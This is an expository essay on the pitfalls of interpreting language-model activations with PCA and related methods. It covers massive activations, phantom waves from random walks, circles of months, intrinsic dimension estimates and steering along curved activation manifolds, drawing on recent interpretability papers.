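In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study the characters that chat models can play. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to act as 275 different roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a reviewer, while answering 240 questions. Another language model checked whether each answer fitted its role. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers for each role, separately for full and partial role-playing, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

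Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. The same number of random vectors with equal variance in every direction would need more than 200. The first component (PC1) ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. Roles' positions along PC1 had a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. The model's default behaviour as an assistant was 3% of the range from one end of PC1, but 27–50% from the nearest end on the other leading components.

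These results suggested that PC1 measures how close a role is to the default assistant. To test this, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector from the default activation and steered the models with the difference. The cosine between this difference and PC1 was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model. Steering away from the assistant made the models take on roles more fully. For example, when told to act as a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Alex Carter and described itself as an experienced software developer. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training. Steering with PC1 itself worked about equally well.

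The steering results make this reading much stronger than the plot alone could, but it still has limits. On ordinary chat responses, the components explained only 19–34% of the variance, because answers also differ in content and wording. Gemma's PC3 had almost nothing in common with the PC3 of the other two models. For new models, Lu and colleagues recommend the difference vector over PC1, because roles in those models might vary most in some other way.

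### Massive activations can take over PC1

PCA is riskier on raw token activations than on averages over many answers. Suppose one of 768 coordinates is 3,000 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest, and every other coordinate has a standard deviation of 3. The extreme coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100, and the other 767 have a combined variance of 6,903. PC1 then explains 93% of the variance. A plot drawn to scale would show two dots, one for the 1% of tokens and one for the rest.

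Massive activations have this effect in real models. Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and found that PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. In some models, nearly all of PC1's variance came from the first token of each text. The table shows PC1's share before and after they recomputed the components without that token.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
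|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token therefore doesn't always work. In Gemma, leaving out all the special tokens, such as the marker that the tokenizer adds at the start of a text, reduced PC1's share to 14.9%. Running Gemma without that marker lowered it to 8.8% even with every token included, so a tokenizer setting can determine whether the first component looks dominant.

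Filtering by norm can catch extreme tokens wherever they occur. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of activations whose norm was more than five times the median reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%.

Pythia-160M develops a dominant first principal component (PC1) during training, and high dimension alone doesn't produce one. In the trained model, PC1's share of the variance rose from 5% in the embeddings to 93% in the fourth layer, stayed high through most of the model and fell to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, it stayed at about 5% or below throughout.

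GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B both depend on the first principal component (PC1) of their activations. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 score with the overall average, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. Using the average score for each token position instead brought GPT-2's loss back to 3.93, so nearly all the information GPT-2 uses from PC1 is the token's position. In Qwen, the loss fell only to 4.44.

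### A score of 99.96% that misses a third of the rest

A dominant PC1 can also make a poor reconstruction look excellent. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance that its reconstruction explains. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, u₁ the fraction of PC1's variance that the reconstruction misses, and u_rest the fraction it misses of everything else. The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the remaining error, so their squared lengths add up:

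u_total = w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u_rest.

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so u₁ is close to zero. The first term then drops out, which leaves

u_rest / u_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 0.99888, so the factor is 1/0.00112, or about 890. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance and missed about 0.037%. Multiplying 0.037% by 890 gives 33%, the share of the variance outside PC1 that it failed to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan found the formula accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models where they measured it.

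The same correction applies to PCA. In GPT-2, the first principal component (PC1) explained 96.85% of the variance on this test (w = 0.9685), leaving 3.15% for the other components. If the first ten components together explained 97.5% of the variance, they would still leave 0.025/0.0315, or 79%, of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

That remaining variance is spread over many directions. In GPT-2, the 64 components after PC1 left 54% of it unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 36%. The sparse autoencoder, which could use 64 vectors per token from a dictionary of 3,072, left 14% unexplained.

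Massive activations also affected which dictionary vectors seemed important. Delisle and Tan ranked the vectors in GPT-2's autoencoders by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. About 94% of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 54% of a random 50. The autoencoders from the two runs had reconstructed PC1 from different mixtures of vectors. When they trained the autoencoders on activations without PC1 and added it back to the output, 27% of the top 50 had no match.

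### Where massive activations come from

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early feedforward layers add extreme values to the residual stream, where they remain until late layers add nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the second layer creates the extreme values and the 31st cancels them.

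Each hidden unit in these feedforward layers computes two values from its input and multiplies them. In the layers that create massive activations, some units compute both values by projecting the input onto almost the same direction, so their output grows with the square of that projection. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map pushes the token's activation towards that direction. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too, because some early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

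Normalisation turns all these tokens into nearly the same vector. Many attention heads use this vector as an attention sink, a default place to put attention. But sinks don't require massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. Attention sinks were almost as common as before, and the model predicted text slightly better.

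Which coordinates become massive depends partly on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed. The three largest coordinates at the attention sink were different in every run, so the index of a massive coordinate has no meaning outside its own training run. They also found that stronger weight decay made the peak values smaller.

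### Checks for a PCA plot

The first check is to compare PC1's share of the variance with all tokens included to its share without the first token, without special tokens, and without the small fraction of tokens with the largest norms. If the share falls sharply, the original plot mostly shows the excluded tokens. An alternative that keeps every token is to remove the projection onto PC1, as in the repairs for cosine similarity.

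Comparing all the eigenvalues shows which components have clearly different variances. With n independent Gaussian activations, an estimated variance has a relative error of about √(2/n), which is 10% for 200 activations. Two components whose variances differ by less than this may swap places or mix in a new sample. If PC2 and PC3 explain similar shares of the variance, there is no good reason to plot one and ignore the other.

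Shuffling each coordinate's values separately across the inputs and repeating the PCA gives a null baseline. The shuffle preserves each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates. A leading component that barely changes after the shuffle comes from a single coordinate with high variance.

PCA can also find a leading direction in pure noise. For n Gaussian points with a variance of 1 in each of d directions, PC1's apparent variance is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 500 points in 2,048 dimensions, this is 9.1.

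An analyst can detect the problem by testing on held-out inputs. If the analyst computes the average and the components from one set of those points and uses them to project new points, the variance along PC1 falls from 9.1 to about 1. For language models, splitting the data by text is safer than splitting it by token, because tokens from the same text resemble one another.

An animated view can show structure that isn't visible in a plot of any single pair of components. The Grand Tour rotates the data smoothly and randomly while projecting them onto the screen, so the viewer eventually sees them from nearly every angle. Each frame is a linear projection that never increases the distance between two points.

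*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) applied the Grand Tour, an animation of rotating projections, to the ten output probabilities of small image classifiers. The classes had similar variances, so PC1 and PC2 were no more informative than PC3. The animation showed that a classifier of handwritten digits learned to recognise the digit 1 only around the 14th pass through the training data, and 7 around the 21st. Viewers can also drag the axes by hand, which revealed that a clothing classifier placed sandals, sneakers and ankle boots along the edges of a triangle, so most confusions were between only two of them. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of another triangle because the classifier confused all three.

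In the three-coordinate example, a Grand Tour would at some point show true and false statements as two parallel bands. The tour works less well on raw activations. A random plane in 2,048 dimensions typically shrinks a separation of 6 between two groups to about 0.2, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction stays at 1. Analysts can tour the first ten or so components instead, but the tour then can't show anything PCA left out. If the classes are known, a better plot uses a probe vector as one axis and shows only examples the probe wasn't trained on.

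## Waves and circles in PCA plots

PCA plots of ordered inputs, such as months, years or training checkpoints, often show arcs, loops and waves. PCA produces some of these shapes even from a random path, so they don't necessarily reflect something the network learned. It helps to start with a case that has no pattern to find.

### A random walk turns into waves

A random walk starts at the origin and takes n steps, each in a new random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to the walk's positions when the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps. In outline:

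1. Give every step length 1. The steps are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two positions counts only the steps they share. After s and t steps, it is about the smaller of s and t. The positions after 100 and 400 steps, for instance, have a dot product of about 100 and a squared distance of about 300, the number of steps between them.
2. Put these dot products in an n × n table. After centring, the table's eigenvectors are the scores that PCA plots, apart from their scale. To see this, let X hold the centred positions, one per row. If XXᵀu = λu, then v = Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX, and the scores along it are Xv = λu.
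3. Before centring, the inverse of the table has 2 on its diagonal and −1 on either side, except in one corner. Multiplying a list w by this inverse gives 2w_t − w_{t−1} − w_{t+1} at step t. For the wave w_t = cos(πkt/n), that equals 2(1 − cos(πk/n)) × w_t. The same wave comes back, multiplied by a constant, so it is an eigenvector. Centring makes the wave level off at both ends of the walk, so k has to be a whole number.
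4. The eigenvalue of the original table is 1 divided by that constant, or about n² / (π²k²).

The score on component k is therefore a cosine that makes k half-cycles over the walk. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, and plotting PC3 against PC1 gives an S-shaped curve. Curves like these, traced by two waves of different frequencies, are called Lissajous curves.

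Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k explains a share 6 / (π²k²) of the variance.

| Component | Half-cycles | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| PC2 | 2 | 15% | 76% |
| PC3 | 3 | 7% | 83% |
| PC4 | 4 | 4% | 87% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. In most places, the observed waves differed from the predicted ones by less than the thickness of the plotted lines. For comparison, PC1 would explain only about 0.2% of the variance among 1,000 independent Gaussian points in the same space. A PCA plot can therefore show this artefact even when its components explain a high share of the variance.

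A linear probe could also easily mislead an analyst into reporting a "time direction". The first half-cosine changes steadily from one end of the walk to the other, so a straight-line fit to PC1 alone explains 98.6% of the variance in the step number.

The result holds for any distribution of steps, as long as they average zero and spread over many more directions than there are steps. It can break down if each step also pulls the position back towards the origin by a fraction α of its distance. For a walk of 1,000 steps, the Lissajous curves look almost unchanged at α = 0.0001 but are unrecognisable at α = 0.1, because each position then has almost no effect on where the walk is a few dozen steps later.

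Neural networks produce many paths of this kind. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, at 1,500 successive steps midway through training. The PCA plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. A token's path through the residual stream is another example. If the layers added perpendicular vectors of equal length, a PCA of that path would show the same parabola whatever the layers were computing.

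### Smooth signals and small shifts

Waves can appear without a random walk. Maxwell Shinn (2023) described "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA produces from data that don't oscillate. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that smoothness over time or space is enough to cause them, as are small shifts between signals. They add that very different datasets can give similar components because they share the same slow variation, so it is hard to tell where a component came from.

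The effect of shifts takes one line of algebra, which *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* sets out for brain recordings. Suppose that every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but that neuron i has its own strength a_i and responds early by a small time τ_i. Its activity is then

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t).

Without the shifts, all the data would lie along a single direction. The shifts add a second direction, and the activity along it follows the slope z′(t), which rises above zero and then falls below it. The next term of the expansion adds a third direction with one more swing. PCA therefore produces a series of waves, even though each neuron has only a single bump. If the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.3 times that of the bell, the second direction has, to a first approximation, about 5% as much variance as the first.

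### Two cases from neural networks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, while studying how small transformers change during training. Each input was a series of examples that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next value. The rules came from a set whose size varied between models. A model could memorise its set or learn ridge regression, a method that also works for new rules.

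The researchers recorded every model's predictions at 2,203 checkpoints and ran one PCA on all of them. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. With sets of intermediate size, the paths first headed towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation.

A random walk also produces a turning point in a plot of PC2 against PC1. Carroll and colleagues therefore checked the turn against a measurement that doesn't involve PCA, the models' error on new rules. This error fell and then rose, and its minimum coincided with the turning point in PC2. They write that they consider the turn meaningful only because of this agreement. The curves also differed noticeably depending on whether they used only evenly spaced checkpoints or logarithmically spaced ones.

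In the second case, *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for successive numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. Phantom oscillations could explain a helix, so the researchers looked for further evidence.

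They first kept only the leading components and found that the network still made most of its predictions nearly as well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because binding energy changes fairly smoothly with the number of protons, and the slow waves of a phantom pattern would also preserve the order of the numbers. The plots also separated even from odd numbers. This is harder to dismiss as a phantom, because an even–odd split is the fastest possible alternation and smoothness suppresses fast waves.

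### Why the months form a circle

Waves can also reflect something the model learned. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to the way people use month names in text. Their theory starts with word embeddings. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)),

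where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are the words' own probabilities. M_ij measures how much more often the two words occur together than chance predicts. It is close to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j). For a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts, M_ij is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that M_ij depends only on the interval between the two words. January and February should then occur together about as readily as November and December. This is roughly true of the months in Wikipedia, where M_ij falls approximately exponentially with the interval.

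Let c_r be the value of M_ij for months r apart. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above, moved along by one place. Now multiply the table by the wave w_m = cos(30° × km), where m is the number of the month. The months r places before and after m together contribute

c_r [cos(30°k(m − r)) + cos(30°k(m + r))] = 2c_r cos(30°kr) × w_m.

Every contribution is a multiple of w_m, so the wave is an eigenvector for any values of c_r. The matching sine wave is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. With k = 1, the two waves place month m at an angle of 30° × m on a circle. The shapes of the waves depend only on the symmetry, and the values c_r determine only how much variance each wave explains.

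For an exponential fall-off, suppose that the similarity shrinks by a factor q with each month of separation, and that "April" counts this April, next April and so on. Apart from the overall scale, the eigenvalue of wave k is

λ_k = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30°k) + q²).

With q = 1/2, this becomes 0.75 / (1.25 − cos(30°k)).

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 43% |
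| 2 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

Each share for k = 1 to 5 is the total for a pair of waves, while k = 6 has only one wave, which alternates from month to month. The months form a circle when plotted on PC1 and PC2. Adding PC3, which rises and falls twice a year, bends the circle into a saddle in three dimensions.

If there are many finely spaced words, such as the 365 dates of the year, the amplitude of wave n approaches

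a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn.

Here the full cycle has length 2, and σ is the distance over which the similarity falls by a factor of e, about 2.72.

### Years make an open, rippled curve

Years don't wrap around, so 1700 need not be close to 2020. The components are still sines and cosines (shifted to average zero), and the amplitude formula still holds, but the components no longer make a whole number of half-cycles. For example, if σ = 1, the first component makes 1.29 half-cycles between the earliest and the latest year. The first two components form an open arc, and later ones add smaller and faster ripples.

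Karkada and colleagues found these curves in embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that the symmetry between years breaks down. The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude from these embeddings. The probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does, and its squared error for years shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components.

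The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B shows similar shapes. In word embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle of months because it is also a verb. The same happens in every layer of Gemma when the prompt is just "May". With the added context of the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. For word embeddings, the theory predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes well, but usually not the overall scale. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has many.

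### The circle survives without its direct evidence

To test whether the circle simply copies a 12 × 12 table of how often months occur together, Karkada and colleagues set all the month–month entries in the Wikipedia table to the value for unrelated words. This removed the effect of every sentence that mentions two months. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, although the PCA again left out "May". The dot products between months closely matched the erased values.

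The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover the order.

The circle is robust because the vocabulary is large. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while erasing 144 entries changes the table by a fixed amount. With enough seasonal words, the erasure barely moves the leading eigenvectors. Keeping only 1,000 dimensions also helps, because the embeddings then retain strong patterns that many words share and lose most of the detail about particular pairs of words.

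### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, meaning other rearrangements that leave the similarities unchanged. Each kind of symmetry has its own set of waves.

For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the rearrangements are transposition and inversion. The predicted pattern is the circle of fifths, the standard arrangement of keys in music theory, and its average cosine with the chord embeddings was 0.98. In a separate test, the assumed symmetry explained 82% of the variation in how often chords occur together, far more than it did under any of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords.

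For stars and constellations, the similarity between two objects should depend on the angle between them in the sky. The waves are then spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. In the activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, the simplest of these waves placed 188 objects close to their true positions, with an average cosine of 0.92. Shuffling the objects reduced the average cosine to 0.12.

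Storan and colleagues also found a weaker version of the sphere in the word statistics of four stargazing guides (0.55, against 0.22 after shuffling). They chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word statistics already correlated with positions in the sky, so this comparison is less convincing than the one with the model.

### The artefact and the real circle share their mathematics

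A random walk is a limiting case of the theory used for years. When σ is large, exp(−|Δx|/σ) is close to 1 − |Δx|/σ, so the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the interval between them, as in a random walk. Each component makes a whole number of half-cycles, and the variance of the kth component falls as 1/k². A walk with a pull towards the origin corresponds to a smaller σ, because the similarity between its positions decays exponentially. The closed circle also has a random counterpart, a walk that ends where it started.

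In all these cases, PCA correctly shows that similarity depends on the interval, but the similarity has different causes. Two positions in a random walk are similar because they share earlier steps, and a second walk would have nothing in common with the first. The similarity between two months comes from a stable regularity in language, which another model trained on other text would also learn.

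A circle of months is therefore good evidence that the similarity between two months depends on the interval between them. Twelve unrelated vectors would fall in the right order around a circle only about once in 20 million tries. If neighbouring months were similar but December and January were not, the months would form an arc.

The same circle is weak evidence that a model computes with an angle. The word embeddings in these experiments also contain the circle, although they only summarise which words occur near each other and were not trained to calculate which month comes five months after November.

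Even when a network has to do circular arithmetic, a PCA plot doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, and have proposed different algorithms for different architectures. The "Clock" algorithm adds angles, while the "Pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of two numbers on the circle and reads the answer from the slice where the midpoint falls. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) applied PCA to first-layer units in the networks named after these algorithms and found the same disc in both.

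### Tests that separate the cases

Four tests help to establish what a wave or circle means.

1. Compare it with a null baseline that is just as smooth. Shuffling each coordinate's values at random destroys the smoothness, so even a meaningless wave would beat that baseline. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for analysing neural activity, instead moves each neuron's whole time series by its own random amount, with the end wrapping round to the start. This keeps each series smooth but breaks the coordination between neurons. The analyst then repeats the entire analysis on the shifted data. Waves will usually appear there too, so the question is whether the real data concentrate more variance in the first few components. With 50 such shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

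2. Predict the amplitudes before looking at the plot. An exponential curve fitted to the plot itself proves little, since a random walk with a suitable pull would fit equally well. It is a stronger test to measure c_r in text and use it to predict the components. Storan and colleagues did this for the months with a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The first four components matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The weaker waves need a check as well. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examined how an image network responds to curves at different orientations, and asked whether the second and third waves were just noise. In artificial data with only the first wave and a matching amount of noise, the higher waves were about a hundred times weaker than in the network. This rules out noise, but any smooth response that isn't a perfect cosine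 would also produce higher waves.

3. Use new data from an independent source. In a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the scores on PC1 have a standard deviation of about 10 step lengths. A second walk projected onto the same direction would typically have one of only about 0.13. Leaving out some steps of the first walk and predicting them would not expose the problem, because they lie between neighbours that the PCA has already used. For months, an analyst can fit the plane on one set of prompts and project activations from differently worded prompts onto it. Repeating the analysis on another training run shows whether the circle depends on the random seed.

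4. Change the activations and measure the output. Kitouni and colleagues stretched their helix along its axis, which shifted the predicted binding energies by a roughly constant amount, while widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. A circle of months calls for a similar test, in which moving an activation by 30 degrees should change the model's answer by one month.

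## Curved sets of activations

A circle of months takes up two dimensions of activation space, but a point on it can move only forwards or backwards through the year. A straight line between two points on the circle leaves the circle. The average of two activations may therefore be unlike any activation the model produces, and a steering vector may push an activation through an empty region on the way to its target.

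Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds. In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks flat up close at every point. Chung and Abbott note that recorded activity often doesn't meet this definition, because it is noisy and the inputs cover the shape only sparsely. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope".

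### One circle, three kinds of dimension

Take two perpendicular arrows a and b of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and let

x(θ) = cos θ × a + sin θ × b.

As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, x traces a circle of radius 1. The circle's intrinsic dimension is 1, because θ alone determines each point. Its linear span, the smallest flat subspace that contains it, has 2 dimensions, and the ambient space has 1,000. PCA would find the span and give two components with equal variance, but it would not show that the points lie on a curve within that plane.

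Opposite points on the circle are 2 apart in a straight line and π ≈ 3.14 apart along the curve. The straight line between them passes through the centre, which is at distance 1 from every data point. For points that are close together, the two distances are much more similar and the line stays much nearer the circle, as the table shows for seven days spaced evenly around the circle.

| Days apart | Straight distance | Distance along the circle | Distance from the centre, halfway along the straight line |
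|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 0.22 |

Between Monday and Tuesday, the straight path almost coincides with the circle. Between Monday and Thursday, it passes close to the centre.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The formula for a curved set is usually unknown, so analysts estimate the set's intrinsic dimension from its points. The two-nearest-neighbour method, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only two distances per point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. Let μ = r₂ / r₁, and let d be the unknown dimension.

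1. Assume that the points near a given point lie at random with constant density. The volume V₁ of the ball that reaches the first neighbour, and the extra volume V₂ needed to reach the second, are then independent and follow the same exponential distribution.
2. The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as the dth power of its radius, so V₁ / (V₁ + V₂) = μ^(−d).
3. For two such volumes, the fraction on the left is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability that μ exceeds a number m is therefore m^(−d).
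4. It follows that ln μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. For N points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

Suppose that for five points, the ratios of the distance to the second neighbour to the distance to the first are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 10. Their natural logarithms add up to 4.84, so the estimate is 5 / 4.84 ≈ 1.03, as expected for a curve. If the ratios were 1.02, 1.04, 1.07, 1.13 and 1.26, the sum would be 0.48 and the estimate 10.4. These ratios are closer to 1 because in many dimensions the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. The relative sampling error for N points is about 1/√N, or 45% for five points and 3% for a thousand.

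Noise can cause much larger errors. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of the 1,000 coordinates of every point on the circle, each noise vector is about 0.03 long, only 3% of the radius. The estimate is then about 1.4 with 20 points, about 3.5 with 100 and about 50 with 1,000. More data make the estimate worse here because neighbours get closer along the circle until noise accounts for most of the distance between them.

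High dimension causes the opposite error, an underestimate. For 10,000 points from a Gaussian cloud in 300 dimensions, the method gives an estimated dimension of only about 100. Even the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as a typical point, so the density varies a lot over that distance.

An analyst can check for both problems by repeating the estimate on random subsets of the points, or with more distant neighbours. An estimate that stays steady across different scales is more credible than one made at a single scale. The scale also determines what the method measures. The nearest neighbours of an activation for "Wednesday" are mostly other Wednesdays in similar sentences, so an estimate based on them reflects how context varies and may miss the circle of days.

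In 2024, Emily Cheng and colleagues applied a version of the method that uses more distant neighbours to five language models. The estimated dimension rose to a peak in the early-to-middle layers and then fell. Comparisons between layers are more reliable than the absolute values, provided every layer uses the same inputs and number of points. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) cites other recent work in which activations spanned many directions overall but had low intrinsic dimension locally.

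### Features with more than one dimension

Points spread across a plane may represent two separate one-dimensional features rather than a single two-dimensional one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a criterion for telling these apart in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A circle of radius 1 doesn't split into independent parts, because if the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8.

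To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 this produced circles of days, months and years of the 20th century, and in Mistral 7B circles of days and months. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems that involve counting forwards through the days or months. Moving the hidden state along the circle changed the answer predictably, which is evidence that the models use the circle to solve these problems.

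### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a language model computes with a curve. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although its input is tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain.

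Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after the first layer, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't establish that there is a single "count" direction.

Removing this six-dimensional subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. A more precise test used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, which left no room for the next word, "aluminum". The researchers edited the activations at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, subtracting the average activation for the true character count and adding the average for another count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

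A curve also makes it easier to compare two numbers. Suppose a count of i characters has the angle 2i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k has the angle 2k degrees. If an attention head rotates the count by 10 degrees, the dot product of the two is

cos(2k − 2i − 10°),

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. With both numbers on a single line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no such peak. In Haiku, the vectors for counts and widths had cosines of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After one head's query and key matrices, the cosine was close to 1 for counts slightly below the line width. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

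The last step is close to linear. In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time.

### Steering along the curve or straight across

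In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of moving an activation from one value of a concept to another. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

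The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes straight paths on which the model also predicted tokens that aren't days.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by fitting a second curve through the model's normal output distributions and adding up how far each steered path deviated from it. A lower total means more normal outputs.

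| Task | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the output along its own curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with R² values of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

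These scores are limited evidence about straight steering, because both paths end at the same activation and so give the same final answer. The paths differ only in the outputs along the way, and this difference matters for reaching an intermediate value, such as an age between two others, but not for changing Monday to Thursday. To use the curve, the analyst must also know the right order of the values in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues say their method still needs testing on more abstract concepts such as refusal and flattery, where nobody has such an ordering.

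Other studies also found advantages to steering along curved paths. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), activations for bell-shaped output distributions with means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve, and steering along a straight line produced distributions unlike any of these. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports larger gains from curved paths on datasets whose activations curve more.

### The toy car

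Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small image model on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rolls through a valley between two hills. The model predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action. An encoder turns each frame into a vector of 64 numbers, and these vectors form a curve on which nearby points correspond to nearby car positions.

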